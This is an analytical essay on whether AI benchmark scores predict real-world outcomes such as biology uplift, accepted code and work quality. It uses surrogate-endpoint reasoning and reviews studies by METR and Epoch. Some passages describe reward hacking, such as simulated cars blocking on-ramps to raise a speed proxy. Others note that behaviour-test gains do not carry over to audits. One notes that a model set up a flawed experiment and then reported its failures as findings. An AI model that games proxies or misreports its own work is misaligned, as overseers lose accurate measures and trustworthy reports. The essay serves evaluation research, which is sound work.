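*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, assume that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it doesn't show in tests. A score that fell while the hazard rose would break this assumption, but so would a score that stayed the same while the hazard rose. The second case isn't the surrogate paradox, but it would mislead a developer just as badly and is probably more common, because nothing has to push the score down.

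### Three changes to one model

Suppose a test has 100 questions about why laboratory procedures fail. The outcome is uplift, the number of extra people per hundred who complete a difficult procedure with the model's help. The original model scores 50 and gives an uplift of 10. Among earlier models that differed only in pretraining, each extra point on the test was associated with 0.5 more uplift. The developer adds strong safeguards to any model that scores 55 or more.

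| Change to the model | Score | Uplift forecast from the score | True uplift | Strong safeguards? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 10 | 10 | No |
| More pretraining | 60 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| Practice on test-like questions | 60 | 15 | 11 | Yes |
| Practice at coaching beginners, replacing some textbook study | 44 | 7 | 14 | No |

The forecast is right for more pretraining because the testers derived it from that class. Practice on test-like questions raises the score just as much, but each point adds only 0.1 units of uplift. Coaching practice makes the model lose some textbook knowledge, which lowers the score by six points and uplift by three units. It also makes the model much better at helping a beginner who is stuck, which adds seven units of uplift that a written test can't measure. Uplift therefore rises by four units while the score falls.

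The developer puts strong safeguards on a model with an uplift of 11 and none on a model with an uplift of 14. A longer test of the same kind wouldn't help, because the scores are already accurate. The developer would have to measure how well people do using the coached model.

### The other routes to a reversal

The coached model reverses the sign through a direct effect. Confounding can also reverse it if developers respond to the scores. Suppose more able models score higher and do more harm. Each extra point goes with one more unit of harm because of ability, but it also prompts the developer to add safeguards that prevent half a unit, so across models harm rises by half a unit per point. Now a developer changes how a model lays out its answers, and the automatic marker wrongly fails many of them. The score falls by ten points although the model's ability hasn't changed. The developer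 responds by removing safeguards that were preventing five units of harm, so harm rises by five units as the score falls. As with the doctors who prescribe stronger drugs when a tumour hasn't disappeared, a decision based on the surrogate changes the outcome.

A change can also lower the surrogate only among people who were unlikely to succeed anyway. Suppose 80 beginners and 20 trained biologists each use a system to plan a laboratory procedure, and the score is the number of good plans. A good plan is necessary for success, and 1% of the beginners who have one succeed, compared with 50% of the biologists. A change makes the system's answers shorter and more technical, so good plans fall from 40 to 24 among the beginners and rise from 8 to 16 among the biologists. The score falls from 48 to 40, but the expected number of successes rises from about four to about eight. *Artificial intelligence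 and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups of users and levels of expertise, which would expose this problem.

AI tests have a further weakness that blood tests mostly lack: the grader may be more accurate on one system's answers than on another's. In Schultzberg's example, an AI grader recognises 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. A change to the system raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%, but the grader recognises only 87% of the new system's good answers, perhaps because of their style. The reported score therefore falls by a quarter of a percentage point. If the test measured a dangerous skill, the developer would think the skill had declined slightly when it had grown. Adding more questions would reduce the random error in the score but would not correct this bias.

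### When developers train on the proxy

The closest formal result in AI research comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise reward. Designers often can't specify exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy for it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) judge a proxy by how it performs under a "base policy", a rule for choosing actions that represents ordinary behaviour before any training on the proxy.

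Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy. Both assign a number to every combination of situation and action. R̃ is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with R over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on R̃ earns less true reward than the base policy. This is the looser version of the surrogate paradox, with training on the proxy as the treatment.

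One of their examples is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The designer wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed, which goes with short commutes when people drive normally. The self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely and average speed rose, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, the negative of total commuting time, fell from about −2,300 to −57,000.

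Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

gain in R ≥ [gain in R̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] ÷ r

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations under that policy. χ² measures how much the new policy changes the mix of situations and actions:

χ² = Σ (new frequency − base frequency)² ÷ base frequency

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for, R̃ − rR, then has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under that policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the mix of situations can raise this mean by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any gain in R̃ beyond that must come from rR, which gives the formula.

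Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, so the square root is 0.6. If training raises the proxy by 0.9, the true reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. If training raises the proxy by only 0.5, the lower bound is about −0.13, so the true reward may have fallen. The proxy can rise by at most √χ², which is 1 here. A correlation of 0.8 therefore rules out a reversal only if the proxy gain is more than 60% of the maximum possible for that χ². With a correlation of 0.5, it would have to be more than 87%.

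*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calculates the exact worst case. This raises the guaranteed gain in the first example from 0.38 to 0.46, but it doesn't change which policies are certain to avoid a reversal. Neither result covers a policy that enters situations the base policy never reaches, because the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad without affecting the correlation.

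The formula suggests that subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ² during training would help. In all five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, while training with a penalty of this kind did better. In the traffic simulation, the true reward improved to about −1,150. However, these results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. A designer who has only the proxy would have to choose the strength some other way.

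The reversal arises differently here than in medicine. A drug can affect the outcome directly, but in Laidlaw and colleagues' model, each combination of situation and action has a fixed true reward, and the policy changes only how often it occurs. The reversal happens because training moves the system towards situations where the proxy and the true reward diverge. Training searches for a high proxy score, so it tends to find such situations if they exist. Drug developers also search for drugs that improve a surrogate, but they test far fewer candidates.

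Of the ways to change a capability score, training on test-like tasks fits this model best. The model also fits a developer who keeps training a system until its score on a test of dangerous skills falls, because a low score is then the proxy for safety. It fits pretraining less well, since pretraining doesn't aim at a particular test. In practice, nobody can calculate χ² for a released AI system's effects in the world, because nobody can list all the situations in which people will use it.

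### Does a valid test make a valid surrogate?

Researchers who study the quality of AI tests mostly borrow their ideas from psychology. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Predictive validity is how well it predicts future performance. A test can have both and still fail as a surrogate for a new kind of change. The invented laboratory test measures textbook knowledge properly and predicts uplift correctly for models that differ in pretraining, but not for the coached model.

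*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) addresses the surrogate question more directly. It reanalyses a randomised trial in which people used language models to identify medical conditions. The models alone identified 95% of conditions from complete descriptions written by doctors. This fell to 83% when the questions came from patients and to 64% when the information emerged over a conversation. Real users with a model's help identified 34%, no better than people without one. A more realistic test could therefore close about half of the gap between 95% and 34%, but the rest depends on what people do with the advice.

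This is strong evidence against reading a score as a forecast of how well users will do, but changes in the score could still be informative. If every ten-point improvement on the test helped three more users in a hundred, the test would be an excellent trial-level surrogate despite the large gap. Checking whether such a relationship holds would take several such trials, each with a different change to the model.

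### The case against the analogy

Nobody randomly assigns AI models to receive more or less pretraining. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways at once, so comparing released models is more like an observational study than a randomized trial. But developers can copy a model, change one copy and test both, which doctors can't do with a patient. This reveals both S1 and S0 for the same model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with older models and found that training on test-like tasks raised their scores on two benchmarks by about 9 and 22 points, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Researchers can then randomly assign people to use one copy or the other to measure uplift. Anyone with access to the model itself can therefore run better experiments than are possible in medicine.

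The small number of independent examples is harder to overcome. Models from the same family share data and training methods, so ten of them may provide little more information than one. Schultzberg simulated a rule meant to ensure that no more than 5% of the changes a company releases based on scores alone fail to help users. When the rule was based on 100 earlier changes, it missed this target in 20% of simulations, and with 400 it missed in 6%. A company that tests small changes to a website might collect that many, but laboratory trials with human participants are too slow and expensive. The shortage of examples is a reason to doubt any estimate of the trial-level association, but medicine has the same difficulty with rare diseases.

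A more serious objection is that researchers rarely observe the outcome. For the most dangerous skills, doing so would be unethical, so they measure something safer instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants that compared how much a new model, Beam, and an existing one, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, because such a small trial could easily miss a moderate effect. Plan quality is also only a surrogate. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes uplift in knowledge from "real uplift", an improvement in what an unskilled person can do in the laboratory.

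*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests a partial solution. Researchers would check that performance on a harmless task predicts performance on similar tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25, before drawing conclusions about more distant ones. This is sensible, but an R² of 0.25 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and the step to the dangerous task remains an assumption. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, reach a similar conclusion about replacing human participants with AI-generated ones. Past data can show that the substitution fails, but can't confirm that it will work for a truly novel treatment. The medical warnings therefore still apply when outcome data are missing, but AI researchers often can't use the medical remedies, which need those data.

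The best argument against the analogy is that AI abilities may be much more closely correlated than drug effects. Epoch AI compared 17 tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. Tests of different kinds of ability had a median correlation of 0.68, almost as high as the 0.79 for tests of the same kind. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. If one general ability also determines uplift, a capability score could work like HIV viral load, which has been a good surrogate for drugs with many mechanisms.

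These figures, though, measure how well scores predict other scores, not how well they predict uplift. They also depend on which models researchers compare. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher when the data span many years, because models separated by years differ on almost any task. Schultzberg shows that such pooling can mislead. Suppose that within each of two classes of change, the effects on the score and the outcome are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. If both effects average −3 in one class and +3 in the other, pooling the classes gives variances of 10 and a covariance of 9. R² is then 9² ÷ (10 × 10), or 0.81, although the score doesn't predict the outcome within either class.

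Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large collection of scores seemed to be a proxy for model size. If so, the high correlations mostly reflect one way of changing the score, building a bigger model. They are a good reason to expect scores to carry over from one increase in scale to the next, but they provide much less support for carrying a score over to a model trained for one narrow purpose. They provide almost no support in the case of refusal training, which can lower a score without removing the ability behind it.

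Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for the correlations between benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on many kinds of tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Test scores look much the same in both worlds, but a change aimed at one skill would raise the others only in the deep world. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller pattern in the scores, in which Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced maths.

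The contingent world is more worrying for judging hazards, because a developer could greatly improve one dangerous skill without much effect on a general score. A highly specialised model may score low even on Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of tests, despite being very capable in its field.

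## Do capability scores predict outcomes equally well across model generations and architectures?

Newer AI models with higher test scores generally do more useful work than their predecessors. But a rise in the score has brought a large improvement in one release and hardly any in another. Researchers seem to have compared architectures, the basic designs of models, on test scores but not on outcomes.

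Each point on a trial-level graph shows the difference in outcomes between two models against the difference in their scores, so researchers need outcomes for both models. Few studies allow this comparison, and almost none randomly assign people to different models.

### Two models with the same index score

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on an index of test scores from the research group Epoch AI, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it.

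Epoch also tests models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the 11 tasks in the October round, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment planning. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help, and Epoch's staff graded the results against the standard they expect of each other.

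*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of that standard on average in the November round. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models were roughly level on the index. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task.

The October round makes this more interesting. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two models' immediate predecessors had both scored 65%. Each company's upgrade therefore gives a rough point on the trial-level graph:

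| Upgrade | Epoch's index | Epoch's work tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | 166 to 174 | 65% to 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 169 to about 174 | 65% to 65% |

Both upgrades seem to have raised the index, but only Anthropic's raised the quality of the work. If this is right, an analyst who used Anthropic's upgrade to estimate how much quality improves per index point would have badly overestimated the improvement from OpenAI's.

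However, the comparison assumes that the tasks and the grading were the same in both rounds. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index on 4 November, between the two sets of scores. The sample is small too, with 11 tasks and one attempt at each. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of, say, 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so a gap of 17 is only just larger than chance would readily produce. I would treat the table as weak evidence about these two companies, but a good reason to run more such comparisons.

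Even the grade for the work is a surrogate for what an employer mostly wants to know, which is whether a model can take over a task. Hong and colleagues point out that a result meeting 65% of the standard is still a failed task, because a manager would reject it or send it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the other models. The otherwise competent report would have misled anyone who didn't check the set-up.

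A model's grade could rise from 65% to 82% without making any task safe to hand over, while a much smaller rise near the top of the scale could make many tasks safe. Epoch has already partly automated making simple charts and removed that task from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that models can do also makes progress harder to see, since the average covers only the tasks that remain.

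### Do newer models do better on paid work?

Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation. A broader measure is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients. Judges compare a model's finished work with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the share of projects in which the model's work was at least as good:

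| Family | Older model | Newer model | Newest model tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 4.2% | Opus 4.8: 8.3% | Fable 5: 15.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 2.5% | GPT-5.5: 6.3% | |

The share rose with each newer model in both families. This is decent evidence that the past year's progress isn't confined to conventional tests, since a model can't produce an acceptable architectural drawing or video by recognising familiar multiple-choice questions. But it shows only that the share and test scores rose together, as any two measurements that improve over time will.

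Tests built from real work also depend on who chose the work. Epoch AI describes APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The tasks went through several rounds of review, including changes suggested by AI to make them harder, and it isn't clear how much this made them differ from ordinary work. A deliberately hard test could miss a large improvement at routine tasks, which may provide most of the economic benefit.

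### Code that passes the tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has made the most detailed comparison of a benchmark with something closer to the outcome it is meant to predict. The benchmark is SWE-benchVerified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and automated tests check whether it works. In a real project, a maintainer also has to read the patch and decide whether to accept it.

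METR (2026) hired four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the problems. The reviewers didn't know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. The adjusted approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

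For a surrogate, the size of this gap matters less than whether a rise in the score brings a similar rise in acceptable patches each time. For the four Anthropic models it did not:

| Upgrade | Problems passed, out of 95 | What the maintainers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 30 to 51 | Many more acceptable patches, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem |
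| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 | 51 to 60 | Hardly any more acceptable patches, but more whose only fault was poor code quality |
| Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | 60 to 63 | Mostly better code quality |

Opus 4 passed nine more problems than 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted almost no more of its patches. Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more, but its patches avoided much of what the maintainers had disliked. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 61, between the last two Anthropic models, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than theirs. The benchmark's automated tests could not detect these differences in quality because they check what the code does, not how well it is written.

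This resembles the bowel cancer trials, where the slope seemed to differ between drug classes but there were too few trials to be sure. A change of nine problems out of 95 is small, and the maintainers' decisions were noisy. Poor code quality may also be the easiest fault to correct. METR thinks better instructions could fix much of it, and a human developer would normally get comments and try again, but the models could not.

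The study also provides some evidence on whether the benchmark is becoming less valid over time. Across all five models, the adjusted approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. This suggests that models are improving faster at passing the tests than at writing acceptable code. But when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too imprecise to support a trend. In one of the three projects, the difference was in the opposite direction. METR treats the trend as suggestive, which seems right. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

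### Do higher scores mean faster programmers?

Measuring uplift properly requires comparing people's work with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this in a randomized trial for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

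At that time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The slowdown surprised people who had expected such models to speed up experts, but it isn't the surrogate paradox, because the trial compared having AI with not having it, and nobody worked with a lower-scoring model. A lower-scoring model might have slowed developers down even more.

METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 with later tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks:

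| Group | Change in time taken when AI was allowed (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The first two rows are about the closest there is to an uplift comparison across model generations. The effect of AI on returning developers' time moved by 37 points in the helpful direction. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives an interval from 7 to 67 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the change. But the developers weren't randomly assigned to old or new models. By the later study, they had more practice with AI and used different software around the models, and six of the original 16 didn't return.

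METR doesn't trust the new estimates, mainly because they leave out some developers and tasks. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The true speed-up is therefore probably larger than the estimates in the table.

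This problem will get worse as models improve, because fewer people will agree to work without a more useful model. Evidence about outcomes will then be harder to collect just when scores are rising fastest. Medical researchers have the same difficulty once a drug becomes standard treatment. They usually compare a new drug with the old one, and AI researchers could do the same by assigning people to a new model or its predecessor. This would also provide the comparison needed to estimate a trial-level association.

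METR has tried several cheaper measurements, and all of them point to larger benefits from newer models:

- In a survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had multiplied the value of their work. They put it at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.
- METR (2026) took 5,305 records of seven of its technical staff using Anthropic's Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times.
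- METR (2026) worked from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Every economic model METR tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output.

To see how the last of these works, suppose that research depends equally on coding and other work, and that output is proportional to the square root of their product. If people produce eight times as much code and the other work is no faster, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. If half of the new code were useless, the factor would be √4, or 2. The reviews by METR's maintainers are a reason to take that possibility seriously, though they covered much older models.

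All three measurements are surrogates for uplift, and each probably overstates it. METR describes the savings in the records as a soft upper bound. In the survey, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how unreliable such impressions had been in the first trial. This bias affects the estimated size of the benefit more than its direction. The models of 2026 likely help developers more than those of early 2025 did.

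### Novices in the laboratory

For dangerous biology, the outcome that matters most is what untrained people can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in a Massachusetts laboratory. Novices worked on five tasks and were randomly assigned to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The number who completed the whole set did not differ significantly between the groups. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences. Few people in either group finished everything, so the trial could have missed a sizeable benefit.

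The results were very different for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), which used eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

The two studies used different people, tasks and measures of success, so they can't show that the difference in their results is due entirely to one testing knowledge and the other practical work. They do show that a fourfold improvement on computer-based tasks is compatible with little or no detectable improvement in the laboratory. A forecast of laboratory uplift based on the computer-based result would therefore need separate evidence to support it.

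Zhang also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. If people already fail to get the best out of a model, improving it further may not help them more. But if the improved model explains things better, uplift could rise faster than the score. Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models would help to settle this, but nobody seems to have published a repeat. The trial of the Beam model compared two models from 2026, but it had only 20 participants and went no further than written plans.

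### Does it matter how the score rose?

The outcome studies compare whole model releases, each of which combines many changes. To find out whether it matters how a model achieved a higher score, researchers have to change one thing at a time.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training on test-like tasks accounted for nearly all of the newer models' advantage at a given amount of pretraining. Some abilities also appear to be "emergent", meaning that small models score no better than guesswork and larger ones suddenly do much better. They found that this jump gradually disappears as models get more training on the test task, because smaller models then begin to beat guesswork too.

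The same test can be a poor surrogate in one model generation and a good one in the next. On a multiple-choice test with four options, models that haven't learned the format all score about 25%, however much they know. Once developers start training models on such questions, scores begin to track knowledge, but they also jump because the models have learned the format. Someone using the scores to monitor a hazardous skill would miss any growth in the skill before that change and overestimate its growth across the change.

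Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same extra training before comparing them. This removes one known difference between generations, but it can't remove differences nobody has thought of, and the comparison is still between test scores rather than outcomes.

Another approach is to use a fresh test of the same skill. Epoch had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly ten years old, so their training data probably included a lot about it. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the hardest setting. Mantell and Stewart report that it won 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel is easier at that setting, since top human players win about 95% of games, compared with 85% in the original. Even so, a model that relied entirely on training data about the original should have done badly at the sequel. The score therefore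 seems to reflect some general skill at such games, although winning a second game is still very different from a real-world outcome.

The closest thing to a direct experiment on whether it matters how a score was raised concerns models' behaviour, not their capabilities. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models in different ways to reduce misbehaviour. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could act badly. Training on similar cases improved the test score, but the models did no better on separate audits of their behaviour. Other training carried over to very different situations. Teaching a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test, where the model itself faced the dilemma, to about zero. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well, and on documents about the principles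 Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped.

Here the test score is the surrogate, S, and the audits stand in for the true outcome, Y. Both treatments improved S, but one improvement was a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, while the other reflected a broader change. Because the test and the family of models were the same, the difference must come from how each treatment improved the score. This shows mechanism-specific validity more directly than most of the drug examples do, since patients, doses and side effects all differ between those trials.

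This is only limited evidence about capability. A model can behave well on a test and badly elsewhere without lacking any skill, because its behaviour depends on what it takes the situation to be. But it can't solve hard new problems on a test without some ability to solve them, so a capability score is harder to inflate than a score for good behaviour, provided the problems really are new. The audits are also tests, designed by the same company, and nobody measured what the models went on to do for users.

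### Why agreement among tests isn't enough

The best evidence for stability is that different tests tend to rank models in the same way, whoever made them. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed published scores from many families of language model in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* and found that a few underlying factors accounted for most of the variation. The families differed mainly in how much computing power they needed to reach a given level on those factors. Scores on simple tests could also predict how well models would later do on more complicated, multi-step tests that involved using tools.

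Later work with newer models, including Epoch's correlations and Kearns's analysis, also finds one dominant factor. This is very useful for forecasting a score on one test from scores on others, and it would be a serious mistake to treat every new model as a complete unknown.

But tests can agree with each other perfectly well without agreeing with the outcome. Suppose that g is a model's general ability, and write

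score on a test = g + e

outcome = g + h

Here e is whatever is specific to one test, and h is whatever affects the outcome but none of the tests. For a coding model, h might include how readable its code is. For a model that helps people in a laboratory, h might include how well the model detects a beginner's misunderstandings.

The correlation between two tests depends only on g and e, so it contains no information about h. Suppose that, across models from many generations, g, e and h are unrelated and have variances of 1, 0.25 and 3. Two tests then correlate at 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, but one test correlates with the outcome at only 0.45. Averaging a huge number of tests removes e, but raises the correlation with the outcome only to 0.5. If h had no variance, this average would predict the outcome perfectly, and any two tests would still correlate at 0.8.

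Comparing models from a single generation makes things worse, because they differ less in general ability. If the variance of g falls to 0.1 and the rest stays the same, the results are:

| Correlation | Many generations | One generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between two tests | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Between one test and the outcome | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Between an average of very many tests and the outcome | 0.50 | 0.18 |

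These numbers are invented, and the true variance of h could be much smaller. But they show how an index could follow progress over several years and still be nearly useless for choosing between two leading models. This pattern would fit the results for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and for GPT-5 and the Anthropic models in METR's study.

The same equations also describe an upgrade from one model to the next. The change in the outcome is the change in g plus the change in h, and the index measures only the change in g. The index predicts outcomes better than expected if developers improve h along with g, but less well if they improve g by methods that leave h unchanged or damage it. The correlations among tests would look much the same in either case, so the only way to tell which has happened is to measure outcomes.

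Narrower scores can capture part of what a single index leaves out. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index, giving GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. (Epoch later revised the overall scores.) On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. That narrower score would be more useful to a software company. Yet the two models tied on Epoch's own work in October, so Fable's lead on even the more relevant score didn't translate into better results there.

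For a hazardous skill, it also matters whether a model is able to do damage, whatever its rank. By October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, which Mantell and Stewart say put it six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test it still built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The index correctly ranked other models higher, but the gap was not a margin of safety.

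### Does the architecture matter?

Most of the outcome studies involve broadly similar models, which generate text one piece at a time. Three departures from this design could change what a score means, although the first concerns training more than architecture.

Reasoning models gain most on problems with several steps and a checkable answer, such as mathematics, so a high score may reflect extended reasoning on well-defined problems as much as broad knowledge. It is unknown whether a score increase from reasoning brings as much uplift as the same increase from more pretraining. Users who can clearly describe their problem may benefit much more than those who can't yet do so. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which makes visible reasoning a weaker guide to how they reached an answer.

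A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, but uses only a few of them at a time. It can therefore store much more than an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation. In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), Jelassi and colleagues found that adding experts, while keeping the number of parameters in use constant, continued to improve memorisation but had diminishing returns for reasoning. On a test of facts, such a model could match an ordinary one that reasons better. An index that combines tests of facts and reasoning would then give the two designs similar scores for different reasons, and an outcome that depended mostly on reasoning would differ between them.

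Diffusion language models start with hidden or scrambled text and fill in many words at once, over several rounds. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) describes one that was competitive on standard tests with an ordinary model of similar size. It also did better than a much stronger ordinary model at completing poems backwards, presumably because it hadn't learned to write only from left to right. Models with different designs can therefore have similar general scores but differ in specific skills, though this particular skill has little practical importance.

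None of this work measures what people achieve with the models, and no published study seems to compare uplift between any of these designs and the usual one. There are plausible arguments for and against scores predicting uplift equally well across designs. Most developers train the different designs on similar text and for similar purposes, so the general ability behind the scores may be much the same. If so, architecture could matter less than training. Similarly, ezetimibe and statins have different targets but lower LDL through the same receptor.

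Architecture can affect outcomes through speed and cost, which most scores leave out. Suppose two models have the same score and give each user the same uplift, but one is cheap enough to attract ten times as many users. Its total effect will be about ten times as large, whether good or bad. Speed could also change the uplift for each person. Someone who gets an answer in one second may ask twenty follow-up questions while another person waits for a single reply.

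Reasoning would be the easiest of the three to study, because developers can offer one model both with and without it. Researchers could randomly assign people to the two versions, measure how well they do on ordinary work, and compare the gain with the difference in scores. They could then repeat the experiment with two models that differ only in pretraining. If a ten-point rise in score produced the same gain in both experiments, that would be much better evidence of stability than another correlation between tests.

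## Does a capability score keep its meaning when the elicitation method changes?

A capability score often doesn't keep its meaning when the elicitation method changes. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, when testers ran it with a standard set of supporting programs, and 55.4% when they used Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

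Changing the elicitation method can change how high a model scores and, separately, what ability a given score implies in the world. A large change in scores can be harmless. A temperature of 50 means different things in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but a formula converts one into the other. Scores from two elicitation methods would be just as easy to reconcile if one formula converted them for every model. If some models gain much more than others, no such formula exists, and the two methods may rank the same models differently.

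A new elicitation method can change the score, S, but it changes the outcome, Y, only if users adopt it too. For example, a tester who allows longer runs may raise S without affecting what anyone does with the model, while a company that builds longer runs into its product may raise both S and Y.

### What each method changes

| Method | What testers change | Who else could do the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
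| Prompting and worked examples | The instructions, sometimes with a few solved problems | Any user who knows what to write |
| Tools and agent software | The programs that let a model search, run code and work in steps | Anyone who installs them |
| More computing at answer time | How long the model can reason or work before it has to stop | Anyone who pays for it |
| Repeated attempts | How many tries the model gets, and which of them count | Anyone who can tell which try succeeded |
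| Fine-tuning | The model itself, through a little further training | Anyone with a downloadable model, or customers whom the developer allows to do it |

Researchers call agent software a "scaffold" or "harness". They usually measure computation in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Fine-tuning is a borderline case of elicitation because it produces a slightly different model. It may reveal an ability that was already there or, like training on test-like tasks, teach the model something new.

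### How far do scores move?

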